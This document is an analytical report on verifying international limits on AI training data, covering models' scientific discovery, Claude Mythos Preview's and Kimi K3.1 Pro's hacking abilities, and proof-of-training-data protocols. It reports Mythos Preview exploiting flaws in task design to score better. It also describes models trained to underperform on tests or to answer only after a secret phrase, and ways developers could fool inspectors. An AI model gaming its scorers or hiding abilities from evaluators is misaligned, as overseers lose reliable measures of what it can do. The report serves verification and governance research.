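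Long chains of inference tend to fail, but a modest gain in reliability at each step removes most of this obstacle. If a derivation has 20 steps and a model gets each right 95 per cent of the time, it will complete the whole chain about 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, the figure rises to 82 per cent. A model that can check its own steps does better still.

The better reply is that the original discoverers needed experiments as well as thought. They ran many that failed and wrote down what worked. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier distinction between systematic facts, which follow from rules, such as which of two decimals is larger, and arbitrary facts, which someone has to observe, such as the year a novel appeared. Laboratory methods fall between the two, because theory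 narrows down the conditions that might work, but researchers have to find out by trial and error which of them do.

Uzunoglu and colleagues model this mathematically. They divide the statements missing from a model's training data into a small "frontier" of plausible candidates and a vast remainder that are almost all false. If each candidate on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true, the ratio of true to false statements that the model produces from the frontier must lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). For example, if every candidate has a one in ten chance of being true, the model will produce nine false statements for each true one.

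A low ratio of right to wrong answers matters little in mathematics, because a computer can often reject the wrong ones easily, but in biology somebody has to test them. A criminal with nine wrong procedures and one right one would need the equipment, materials and skill to find out which one worked, and a novice might not recognise success.

The researchers also derive limits on how often a model will make discoveries. These depend mainly on the monofact rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of documents. Ecologists reason similarly that if many species turn up only once in a survey, the survey probably missed many more. When a model's confidence closely matches the facts and the collection is large, its probability of producing a true new statement from the frontier is at most about β times the monofact rate. The lower limit is about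 α times the monofact rate, reduced further by the share of the model's new statements that fall outside the frontier.

The researchers tested this by training models on collections with different monofact rates. The models had two tasks: proposing chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and proposing changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. An answer counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cut-off. Models trained on more monofacts made more discoveries in both fields and in both model families. Monofacts from one science also helped in another, as long as the model had some data from the second.

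A filter required by treaty that deletes rare specialist papers should remove the facts in them and also make a model worse at finding new results in that specialty. But it would leave in rare facts from neighbouring sciences, which may help the model fill the gap. The experiment doesn't fully support the critics' argument, because its models had trained on data from the field in which they made their discoveries.

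### Models that stop at 1913 or 1930

A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before some discovery and see whether it makes that discovery. Telling a modern model to ignore what happened later does not reliably work, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out, so researchers have to train such models from scratch. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested an ambitious version that would test whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

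Language models trained only on old text have so far shown only a limited ability to learn what that text leaves out. Levine and colleagues trained one of the largest, the 13-billion-parameter talkie, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested models of this kind on programming in Python, a language that did not exist until decades later. They gave the models a few example programs in the prompt and 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some problems, but every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model turned a program for encoding a message into one for decoding it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Larger models did better, though progress was slow.

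These results are weak evidence against rediscovery by a leading model. Talkie is small, and its training text is poor because software had to read it from scanned pages. In the researchers' tests, a model trained on such text learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. By April 2026 the researchers were training a larger model that they hoped would match GPT-3, but GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is years behind the systems that worry governments.

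Leading systems have begun to produce results that no training document contained. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that, while they were working on their paper, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Models also contributed to a construction, announced by OpenAI, in which a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow breaks down in finite time. In mathematics, defenders of filtering can no longer safely assume, as they reasonably could in 2025, that language models are bad at original work. This makes the argument about long chains of inference much weaker.

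The argument about experiments has weakened less. A mathematician can check a counterexample by calculation, and a model can try thousands of mathematical ideas entirely on a computer. It has no comparable way to test whether an altered pathogen would spread. The gap would narrow if simulations became accurate or if models could control automated laboratories. It is already narrower for hacking, because a model can practise on real software.

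### Telling a leak from an inference

The historical models also show that filters can miss material they are meant to remove, which is a problem for inspectors. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents with signs of a later date, but an earlier version of talkie could still identify the president of the United States in 1936 and some of his legislation. The larger version learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training data through modern documents with wrong dates and modern introductions to old books.

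Further modern influence may have entered after pretraining. The researchers used one of Anthropic's models to grade talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, and they accept that this inevitably made talkie more modern. The grading was enough to make a smaller version begin answering in numbered lists, even though the researchers had taken care at the start to avoid modern conversations as training data.

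These facts are easy to recognise as leaks because nobody could have deduced them. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a systematic test for such leaks in another historical model, using questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model whose training data should stop at 1913 can answer questions about many later events, the data almost certainly include later text.

The same test would be much less conclusive for science. An inspector could ask a model questions whose answers appear only in the listed papers. A high score would be suspicious, because the developer might have deliberately breached the treaty by training on the papers. But the filter might also have missed a few copies, or the model might have learned the contents from another model. The model might also have worked out the answers itself, which would not be a breach. As models get better at reasoning,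 this last explanation will become more believable, and cheating will be harder to prove from the finished model alone.

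## Hacking skill: Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A treaty on training data might also try to keep hacking out of AI models. More than half the questions in WMDP, the standard proxy test for dangerous knowledge, concern cybersecurity. But breaking into software is largely a skill, rather than a body of facts like virology, and a model can improve at it by practising. Anthropic says it never set out to make Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, good at hacking, yet the model became very good at it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says it made Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the same year, worse at hacking by removing material from its training.

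### Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, mostly ones that build or maintain important software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning.

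The improvement over Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was sudden. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. Those 181 successes may include repeats of the same attack. In a formal version of the test, which left out some of the browser's usual protections, Anthropic found that almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models when the researchers removed those flaws.

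Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attribute the hacking ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision, and add that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme for selected users, gives much the same explanation.

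That statement describes what Anthropic intended, not what the model was trained on. According to the system card, the training data included public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and text written by other models. Anthropic filtered this material but does not say whether it removed anything about security. The public web contains decades of security bulletins, tutorials and accounts of past attacks, and Mythos Preview probably learned from many of them. Mythos Preview therefore shows that a developer can produce a model skilled at hacking without aiming to, but not that the model would have been as skilled if Anthropic had excluded every text on hacking.

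Carlini and colleagues point out that the previously unknown flaws the model found cannot have appeared in its training data, so it must have discovered them. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. A treaty could list published flaws as forbidden material, but not flaws that nobody had yet found.

Outside testers confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking skill since 2023. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. AISI found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access. In other external tests, which Anthropic summarises in the system card, it completed a simulated company network attack that would take an expert more than 10 hours, which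 no other leading model had done.

In the same tests, however, Mythos Preview failed on a simulation of an industrial control network, and the networks it defeated had no active defenders and little monitoring. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports AISI's finding that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own. Anthropic considers the external results a lower bound on the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on computation.

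### How a model learns by practising

Reinforcement learning can give a model a skill that it did not learn from any document. The developer gives the model a task, a computer to attempt it on and a program that scores the result. The model makes many attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely. The cycle repeats, often with harder tasks. The model learns from its own attempts, which did not exist when training began. Moonshot's technical report on an earlier model, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a general shift towards models that learn by interaction and "acquire new skills beyond their training distribution".

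Programming suits this method because a computer can check the answers by running tests. Hacking suits it too, since software can confirm many kinds of flaw automatically. When Anthropic reported 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, every one proved to be real. Carlini and colleagues used automatic checks to test their models and do not say that Anthropic used them in training, but a developer could easily turn such a check into a reward. A check in software may take seconds, whereas in biology someone has to run an experiment to find out which of ten proposed procedures works.

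Filtering could still slow this kind of learning, because practice strengthens only what a model sometimes gets right. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task once in 100 attempts. A thousand attempts would give the algorithm about ten successes to learn from. If removing all the security texts cut the success rate to one in 100,000, a thousand attempts would have only a 1 per cent chance of producing even one success, and training on that task would stall.

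The developer could get past this obstacle without using any forbidden material. A model will start the hacking task with a better chance of success if it has practised ordinary programming skills, such as working out why programs crash or finding its way around a large, unfamiliar program. How far these skills can replace knowledge of past attacks is an empirical question. Mythos Preview can't be used to answer it, because the model probably had both the skills and the knowledge.

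It is also uncertain how much of the model's skill came from reinforcement learning. In *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, the machine-learning researcher uberdavid suggests that Anthropic ran an unprecedented amount of it on programming tasks. The post also notes that the system card describes many cases where the model found an assumption in a task's design and violated it to get a better result. Hackers do something similar, and training may accidentally reward the habit whenever a task has a badly designed scorer. This explanation is plausible, but uberdavid calls it informed speculation and acknowledges that Anthropic has not confirmed how it trained the model.

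### Listing practice tasks

To cover hacking, the illustrative clause would need an annex that lists practice tasks as well as documents. Negotiators could start from the categories Anthropic uses to monitor Mythos Preview. One covers uses that are almost never innocent, such as developing computer worms. Another covers uses that have some innocent purposes but could do great harm, such as writing working attacks. Searching for flaws falls in a milder category, because most people who do it have good reasons. A treaty could forbid training tasks that reward a model for writing worms or working attacks, and permit tasks that reward it for finding flaws.

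Such a rule would be clear enough to apply to the most obvious cases. A set of exercises in breaking into simulated company networks, for example, has few uses other than training or testing hackers. Developers would need an exemption for tests, since they have to measure a model's hacking skill to know whether it is dangerous. But the same exercises could also be used for training, and an inspector who found them on a company's computers could not tell from the files alone how the company had used them.

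The larger difficulty is that ordinary programming work overlaps with hacking. Programmers spend much of their time finding out why software fails. To repair a security flaw, they have to locate it, understand what would trigger it and check that the repair works. A model that practises this also practises most of what an attacker does. On another page about Project Glasswing, Anthropic calls Claude Mythos Preview's strength in security a direct result of its broader ability to understand and modify complex software.

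If this is right, a developer could avoid every task in the annex and still produce a model like Mythos Preview. A treaty could prevent that only by restricting programming practice in general, which would damage one of the most valuable commercial uses of AI. Governments that want their own companies to succeed are very unlikely to agree to this. O'Brien is less pessimistic. After the Deep Ignorance experiment, he thought it might well be difficult to remove offensive security knowledge without harming other software skills, but he had expected the same difficulty with biology before the experiment.

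Breaches would also be hard to prove. A developer accused of secretly training a model to hack could attribute the ability to general improvements in programming, as Anthropic did. Tests of the finished model could measure its hacking skill but not establish how it acquired that skill.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried exclusion anyway, saying when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 that it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks while keeping general programming skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools about a week earlier, so Moonshot had a commercial reason as well as a public-spirited one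 to look careful.

Moonshot apparently had not planned to include the material. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company discovered security content in its mid-training data and vulnerability research tasks among its reinforcement-learning exercises. (Mid-training comes between pretraining and the final rounds of training, and uses more carefully chosen text.) This is useful evidence for a treaty because it suggests that a developer can find and remove practice tasks as well as documents, but it also suggests that a developer could break a ban on such tasks without realising it. The reinforcement learning for K3.1 Pro covered hundreds of fields, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, and an inspector would have to look for hacking in all of them.

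The exclusion Moonshot described covered only these later stages. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by further training an existing model, Kimi K3, so the new model would have started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. The result therefore shows what happens when a developer stops adding to a model's hacking skill. It doesn't test leaving hacking out from the beginning, the way O'Brien and colleagues left out biology.

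### The test results

Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without the restrictions. On xdev-bench-hard, the company's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81.0 per cent of the problems and the unrestricted version solved 90.5 per cent. The table adds the other security scores that IT之家 published, with two other Chinese models and two leading American ones for comparison. A dash means there is no reported score.

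| Test | K3.1 Pro | Unrestricted version | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xdev-bench-hard | 81.0 | 90.5 | 57.1 | 85.7 | – | – |
| ExploitBench | 74.7 | – | 54.4 | – | 91.0 | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | – | 15.0 | – | 34.5 | 42.4 |

The restrictions lowered the model's success rate on xdev-bench-hard from 90.5 to 81 per cent, or by about a tenth. The filters in the Deep Ignorance experiment removed more than 40 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing on biology questions, though a multiple-choice test and a hacking exercise are very different measures. An attacker can also try again. If every failure were due to chance, a second attempt at each problem would raise K3.1 Pro's success rate from 81 to 96 per cent. The model probably cannot solve some of the problems however often it tries, so the real gain would be smaller,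 but the lower success rate would still not hinder a patient attacker much.

The result does fit Moonshot's narrower aim of not advancing the frontier. K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's model on the internal test, but would have beaten it without the restrictions. On ExploitBench and ExploitGym, it was well behind the American models. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot accepts that the model can still identify security flaws, but says it is worse at this than other advanced models.

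If a treaty adopted the promise not to exceed the best existing model, however, each new model from a less cautious developer would raise the limit on what everyone else could publish. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an earlier AISI estimate that open models were four to seven months behind the leading ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. With that lag, developers who kept the promise would still publish models with today's most dangerous hacking abilities within the year.

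Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor at hacking despite the restrictions. This is what one would expect from Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, since general programming practice continued and hacking skill rose with it. Another possible explanation is that the filter missed some hacking tasks. The published scores don't distinguish between the two.

They also don't show how much the restrictions reduced programming ability. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of working at a computer's command line, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. On Program Bench, another programming test, it scored less than half as much as Opus 5.5. To show the reduction, Moonshot would have to publish the unrestricted version's scores on the same tests.

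### What outsiders could check

Nobody outside Moonshot had verified the results when the company announced them in October, but governments had tested the earlier model, K3, which the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling from Claude. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. K3 completed a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but The Decoder reports that it was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. The agencies also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, which may be one reason Moonshot turned to the training data for its successor.

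Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, on 4 November 2026, as promised. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release. Anyone with enough computing power can now test how well K3.1 Pro hacks, but confirming the reduction from 90.5 to 81.0 requires the unrestricted version, which they don't have.

Attackers can also retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence permits fine-tuning and redistribution, with conditions that apply mainly to large businesses. Moonshot's comparison measured the model as the company had trained it and did not test how well it resists tampering. An attacker could fine-tune it on public writing about security or give it the kind of practice tasks that Moonshot had removed. The main obstacle may be the model's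 size. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes in their usual form, and even a heavily compressed copy needs about 1.4 terabytes. A criminal could not run that on a home computer but could rent suitable machines, and a government would have no difficulty.

Outsiders know more about what Mythos Preview can do than about how Anthropic produced it. Software makers have confirmed and repaired some of the flaws it found, but in April less than 1 per cent of them had been fully patched. Most of the rest remain secret because publishing them before they are repaired would help attackers. Anthropic therefore published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased findings, so that outsiders can later confirm that the company already had them. It also hired security experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and they gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent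 of cases.

There is no comparable check on either company's account of its training. There is only Anthropic's word that it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and only Moonshot's word about what it removed. Neither claim is implausible, but Anthropic would rather be known for a surprising discovery than for deliberately building a hacking tool, and Moonshot benefits if foreign governments believe that its open models are safe. Moonshot could remove much of the doubt about its claim by letting AISI and CAISI test the unrestricted version under secure conditions. The tests would show whether the restrictions worked, though the agencies would still have to trust Moonshot that the two versions differed only in the material it said it had removed.

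## Proof of training data: checking what a model learned from

A proof of training data is a protocol that a developer uses to convince an inspector which data produced a given model. It is meant to spare outsiders from taking the developer's word, as they must with Moonshot's account of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Researchers have built working versions for small models and improved them considerably since 2023. These protocols are good at confirming that a developer used the data it declared, but much worse at ruling out that it used other data.

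### Committing to the data in advance

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud define the problem and propose a protocol. They assume that the developer may lie, and that the inspector can see the data, code and parameters and will keep them secret.

Before training starts, the developer runs every document through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash. The developer joins all the hashes, adds a random number of its own, and hashes the result. This final hash is the seed for a random number generator, which sets the model's initial parameters and the order in which it will train on the documents.

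Without the seed, a developer could train on forbidden papers and then invent an innocent training history for the model. It could claim that the initial parameters were already close to the final ones, or write documents that push the parameters in a chosen direction. With the seed, swapping a single document changes the initial parameters and the order of all the other documents, so the developer would have to train again to find out which final parameters the new history produces. Choi and colleagues argue, without a full proof, that finding a false history that ends at the right parameters would take an impractical amount of computation.

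During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, as large developers already do. The data, code, settings and checkpoints make up the training transcript. The inspector recalculates the seed from the data, then confirms that the first checkpoint has the right initial parameters and that the last one is the model in question.

### Checking the transcript

The inspector can check the training between two checkpoints by re-running it. The inspector loads the earlier checkpoint, trains it on the declared documents in the declared order, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Chips introduce tiny random differences, so the two never match exactly even when the declaration is true, and the inspector has to allow for small discrepancies. Re-running a segment takes as much computation as training it did the first time, so the inspector can check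 only a few segments this way.

The memorisation test is cheaper. For a while after training on a document, a model predicts it slightly better than similar documents it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this using the loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts a text:

memorisation of a document = average loss on unseen documents − loss on that document

If the developer used a document when it claimed to, this number should jump between the checkpoints before and after that point, then gradually fade. Choi and colleagues found this effect in a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and in published models of up to 1 billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training.

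The inspector needs only about 1 per cent of the documents for this test. The test requires four sets of measurements, and measuring the loss on a document takes about a third as much computation as training on it. The test therefore uses 4 × 0.01 × ⅓, or about 1.3 per cent, of the original computation. Re-running segments takes additional computation. The main experiment had 18 segments, so re-running one would have added 5.6 per cent.

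Choi and colleagues then tried to deceive their own protocol.

| What the dishonest developer does | Result |
|---|---|
| Joins the beginning of one training run to the end of another, to hide the second run's early data | Caught: the parameters jump at the join, and the model has no memory of the documents before it |
| Invents checkpoints to smooth over the jump | Caught: the invented checkpoints show no memory of the declared documents |
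| Skips some of the declared documents | Flagged, even when it skips only 5 per cent of a segment |
| Trains on extra documents without declaring them | Missed by the memorisation test; caught if the inspector re-runs the right segment |

The protocol is weakest against training on extra, undeclared documents, which is what a state that wanted to cheat on a treaty would do. In the experiments, adding undeclared web text equal to 50 per cent of a segment's data, or programming code equal to 5 per cent, moved the parameters unusually far, so the inspector knew where to look. But a developer could hide this movement by skipping some declared documents to make room for the undeclared ones. Choi and colleagues concede that they would miss a modest addition confined to a few segments.

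A developer may need to add only a small amount of forbidden data to cheat. Suppose it secretly trains on 25,000 forbidden papers of about 6,000 tokens each, or 150 million tokens. If a run the size of the Deep Ignorance experiment, 550 billion tokens, were divided into 18 segments and the papers were all in one, they would make up about 0.5 per cent of that segment. That is a tenth of the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested. An inspector who re-ran two segments at random would have a one in nine chance of choosing the one with the papers, and even then the difference might be too small to distinguish from the chips' random variation.

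Choi and colleagues could not test the model's memory of undeclared documents because they assumed the inspector would not know what those documents were. A treaty inspector might do better, because they would have the list of forbidden papers and could measure how well each checkpoint predicted them. If the model suddenly improved on those papers but not on similar ones, the inspector would know which segment of training to re-run. Choi and colleagues did not try this, and it might fail if the developer had paraphrased the papers or if the model's memory of them faded before the next checkpoint.

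The protocol also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the data during training and the developer cannot hash that data in advance. The protocol could not have confirmed Moonshot's claim to have removed hacking exercises.

### Improvements since 2023

The biggest advance came in September 2026 with *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026). Its software makes an entry for every update instead of waiting for a checkpoint every thousand steps. Each entry contains short fingerprints of the parameters before and after the update, a hash of the documents used, and a hash of the previous entry, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain. Once an entry is fixed, a random draw decides whether the software will repeat that update and compare the results. In the experiments, it repeated 1 per cent of the updates.

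Liu and Sharma tested this method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, it slowed training by at most 19 per cent and used at most 11 per cent more memory. It reliably detected undeclared additions that Choi and colleagues' statistical tests missed. The record also contains a hash of every passage of a fixed length, so an inspector can check whether a particular passage was in the training data. The check finds exact copies but not paraphrases or translations.

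If the software repeats 1 per cent of updates, the chance of catching a developer who falsified *k* of them is about 1 − 0.99^*k*, which reaches 95 per cent at about 300 falsified updates. At half a million tokens per update, roughly what Choi and colleagues used, the 25,000 papers would fill 300 updates, and the software would probably catch the developer. But developers usually train larger models with more tokens per update. At 5 million, the papers would fit into 30 updates, and the chance of detection would fall to 26 per cent. Repeating 10 per cent of the updates would raise it to 96 per cent, but would mean doing a tenth of the training twice.

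The more serious weakness for a treaty is that the checking software runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer cannot extract it or forge its behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for their purpose of helping scientists trust one another's published results, but an intelligence service would have far more time and skill to break the disguise. Liu and Sharma also describe a version with stronger cryptographic protection, but they use disguised code in their practical system because it is faster.

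Other recent protocols focus on how the inspector chooses which segments of training to re-run. A developer that knew the choice in advance could prepare those segments honestly and cheat in the rest. *SciCheck* (2026) has the developer publish hashes of its checkpoints first, then chooses segments using a random number that did not yet exist, such as one from the next block of a blockchain. The developer can then delete the segments that were not chosen, which saves a lot of storage. *OVIG* (2026) delays the choice in a similar way and has a committee do the re-running, accepting the developer's claim only if a majority agrees. Treaty members could adapt this by appointing a committee from several countries. *ReplayAudit* (2026), designed for companies that hire someone else to fine-tune a model, chooses segments partly at random and partly by unusual readings in the training log.

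### Looking for forbidden papers in the declared data

Even with an honest transcript, the inspector still has to find out whether the declared data contain anything forbidden. Suppose a developer declares 400 million documents, and 25,000 of them are forbidden papers. They make up 0.00625 per cent of the collection, or one document in 16,000. If the inspector draws *n* documents at random, the chance of getting at least one forbidden paper is

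1 − (1 − 0.0000625)^*n*

This reaches 95 per cent at about 48,000 documents. A sample of that size would contain three forbidden papers on average.

The calculation assumes that the transcript includes every document the developer used. It also assumes that the classifier recognises every forbidden paper and never flags a harmless one. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless documents, it would add about 480 false alarms to the three real finds. Experts who spent ten minutes reading each false alarm would need about 80 hours to get through them.

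That is a manageable amount of work, which is the main reason to take a sample. Running a classifier over the whole collection might be affordable, since O'Brien and colleagues' complete filter added less than 1 per cent to the cost of training. But with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the experts would then have to read 4 million harmless documents.

An inspector who found a forbidden paper also could not be sure the developer had cheated, because honest developers' filters miss some too. A filter as good as O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist could leave tens of thousands in the data. If it left 80,000, the inspector's sample would contain about ten, and the honest developer would look worse than the cheat with 25,000. A treaty would therefore have to allow some rate of forbidden documents, and a cheat could stay below it. A narrower list of forbidden material would reduce the problem, because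 honest developers' filters would have less to miss.

A developer could also disguise the documents to evade inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, warns that a developer might obscure biological sequences so that an inspector would not recognise them. The paper suggests that the inspector could compare the frequencies of words or symbols with those in ordinary data, ask the developer to trace a random sample to its sources, or test whether the data is unusually hard for an existing model to predict. None of these checks is reliable yet, and unusual data may have an innocent explanation, such as a rare language.

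### Proving that nothing else happened

A developer can prove that it used a document by pointing to where the document appears in the transcript, but to prove that it did not, it has to show that the document is absent and that the transcript omits no relevant training. Because of this completeness problem, Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses, which requires inspectors to monitor the chips themselves.

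The problem is much smaller for a published model. The transcript ends with a particular set of parameters, and anyone can compare their hash with the published model's. If the developer had secretly fine-tuned the model after the transcript ended, the hashes would differ. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes matching every publicly available model to a verified training run in this way, which would make any model without a match suspect.

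The inspector also has to know about any earlier models that contributed to the one being checked. The seed in Choi and colleagues' method shows that a model started from random parameters, so it did not start with knowledge from an earlier model. But developers often continue training an existing model, as Moonshot did when it built K3.1 Pro from K3, and they would then need a transcript for the earlier model too. If another model wrote some of the training data, the inspector might also want to know what that model was trained on. If it belongs to a foreign company, that company is unlikely to supply its transcript to help a competitor.

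Inspectors need to check the training code as well as the data. Baker and colleagues describe a developer whose supposed training program ignores the documents and copies in parameters that the developer computed elsewhere and hid in the data files. Re-running that program would reproduce the declared checkpoints exactly. The inspector would have to confirm that the program really trains the model, for instance by replacing part of the program with trusted code and seeing whether the result changes.

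A proof of training data does not solve the completeness problem for secret models. A government could present an accurate transcript for its public model and keep a second model, fine-tuned on forbidden papers, in a military laboratory. The extra training could be as small as the attack on the Deep Ignorance models, which used two chips, whereas Baker and colleagues designed their verification system for projects that use thousands of chips for months. A proof of training data would therefore be more useful against criminals than against a state's weapons programme.

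### Protecting the developer's secrets

No government is likely to let a rival's inspectors read the data and parameters of its best models. Choi and colleagues left confidentiality to later work, but they suggest that the developer might hand over only hashes and supply the real files inside an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

The hashes would work as a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. If the developer later shows an inspector a document, the inspector can confirm that it is the one the developer committed to. Developers could start making these commitments almost immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a registry of training transcripts would take less than a year to set up. But a commitment only prevents later changes, so someone still has to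 examine the contents.

A zero-knowledge proof could in theory let inspectors check training data without seeing it. Such a proof shows mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing its private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that every batch of training documents came from a committed collection and satisfied declared eligibility rules. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer commits to its data and an auditor later requests the results of calculations on that data. A treaty inspector might use something like this to run a classifier over the data without reading it.

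These proofs are still far too slow for large models. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites a small image model whose 1.5-second computation took 16.7 seconds to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a single step of a low-compute kind of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on one chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to pretraining, a three-month run would take 250 years to prove on the same chips. Proving a random one in a thousand steps would still double the computation. Researchers are working on faster proofs, but a treaty signed in the next few years could not depend on them for pretraining.

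Secure hardware is much faster. Some AI chips can run a program in a sealed environment that the owner cannot read or change, and produce a signed record of what ran. An inspector's program could then examine the data and report only the result. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that Nvidia's version worked only on single chips and was not designed to resist advanced physical attacks. Both sides must also trust the chip's maker, and China would have good reason to doubt a sealed environment designed in America. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach.

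The alternative is a data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard together. It could be fairly small, because the inspectors would re-run only a fraction of each training run. Scher and Thiergart estimate that partial re-running there would take one to five years to develop, but they call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan combines a jointly verified data centre with checking devices in ordinary ones.

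Of the three, the jointly guarded data centre seems the most promising for rivals, because neither has to trust the other's hardware or wait for a breakthrough in mathematics. But it would put copies of both countries' most valuable models in one building, and each side would worry that the other's inspectors might steal them. The data centre would also need chips that can reproduce each developer's training closely enough to compare checkpoints, which may be difficult if the developers use different or secret chip designs.

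### Testing the model instead

An inspector could ignore the training data and test whether the finished model has the forbidden ability. The developer would not have to reveal its documents, and the test could detect knowledge the model gained by distillation or inference. Scher and Thiergart set three conditions: the inspector must have the right model, both sides must be able to protect their secrets, and the test must measure the ability well. They consider the first two nearly solved in theory for simple tests, though not on hardware secure against a state. The third remains difficult because testers often cannot be sure they have drawn out everything a model can do.

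If the model fails to answer the questions, it may lack the knowledge, but the developer may also have trained it to refuse, to give wrong answers under test, or to answer properly only after a secret phrase. Trial fine-tuning can help the inspector tell whether the knowledge is missing or suppressed. The inspector trains a copy of the model on a small amount of related material and measures how quickly its score rises. Suppressed knowledge usually comes back fast. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, for example, a model that had unlearned biology recovered it far sooner than models trained on filtered data.

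A slow recovery is therefore decent evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, but it does not prove that the developer left the material out of training. Shilov and colleagues trained their SGTM model on the biology text and then deleted the parameters reserved for it, and the model recovered just as slowly. A developer who did the same under a ban on training with listed material would break the ban and still pass the test.

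The inspector also has to decide what counts as slow relearning. The best comparison would be a filtered model of the same size and design, but training one would cost about as much as training the original. Smaller filtered models could give a rough guide, though a model's size can affect how fast it relearns a subject. A weak model may also fail regardless of what it was trained on.

A high score would be a good reason to demand the transcript and re-run parts of it, though it would not prove a breach, because the filter may have missed some papers or the model may have inferred the answers. Testing could therefore help inspectors decide where to use more resource-intensive checks.

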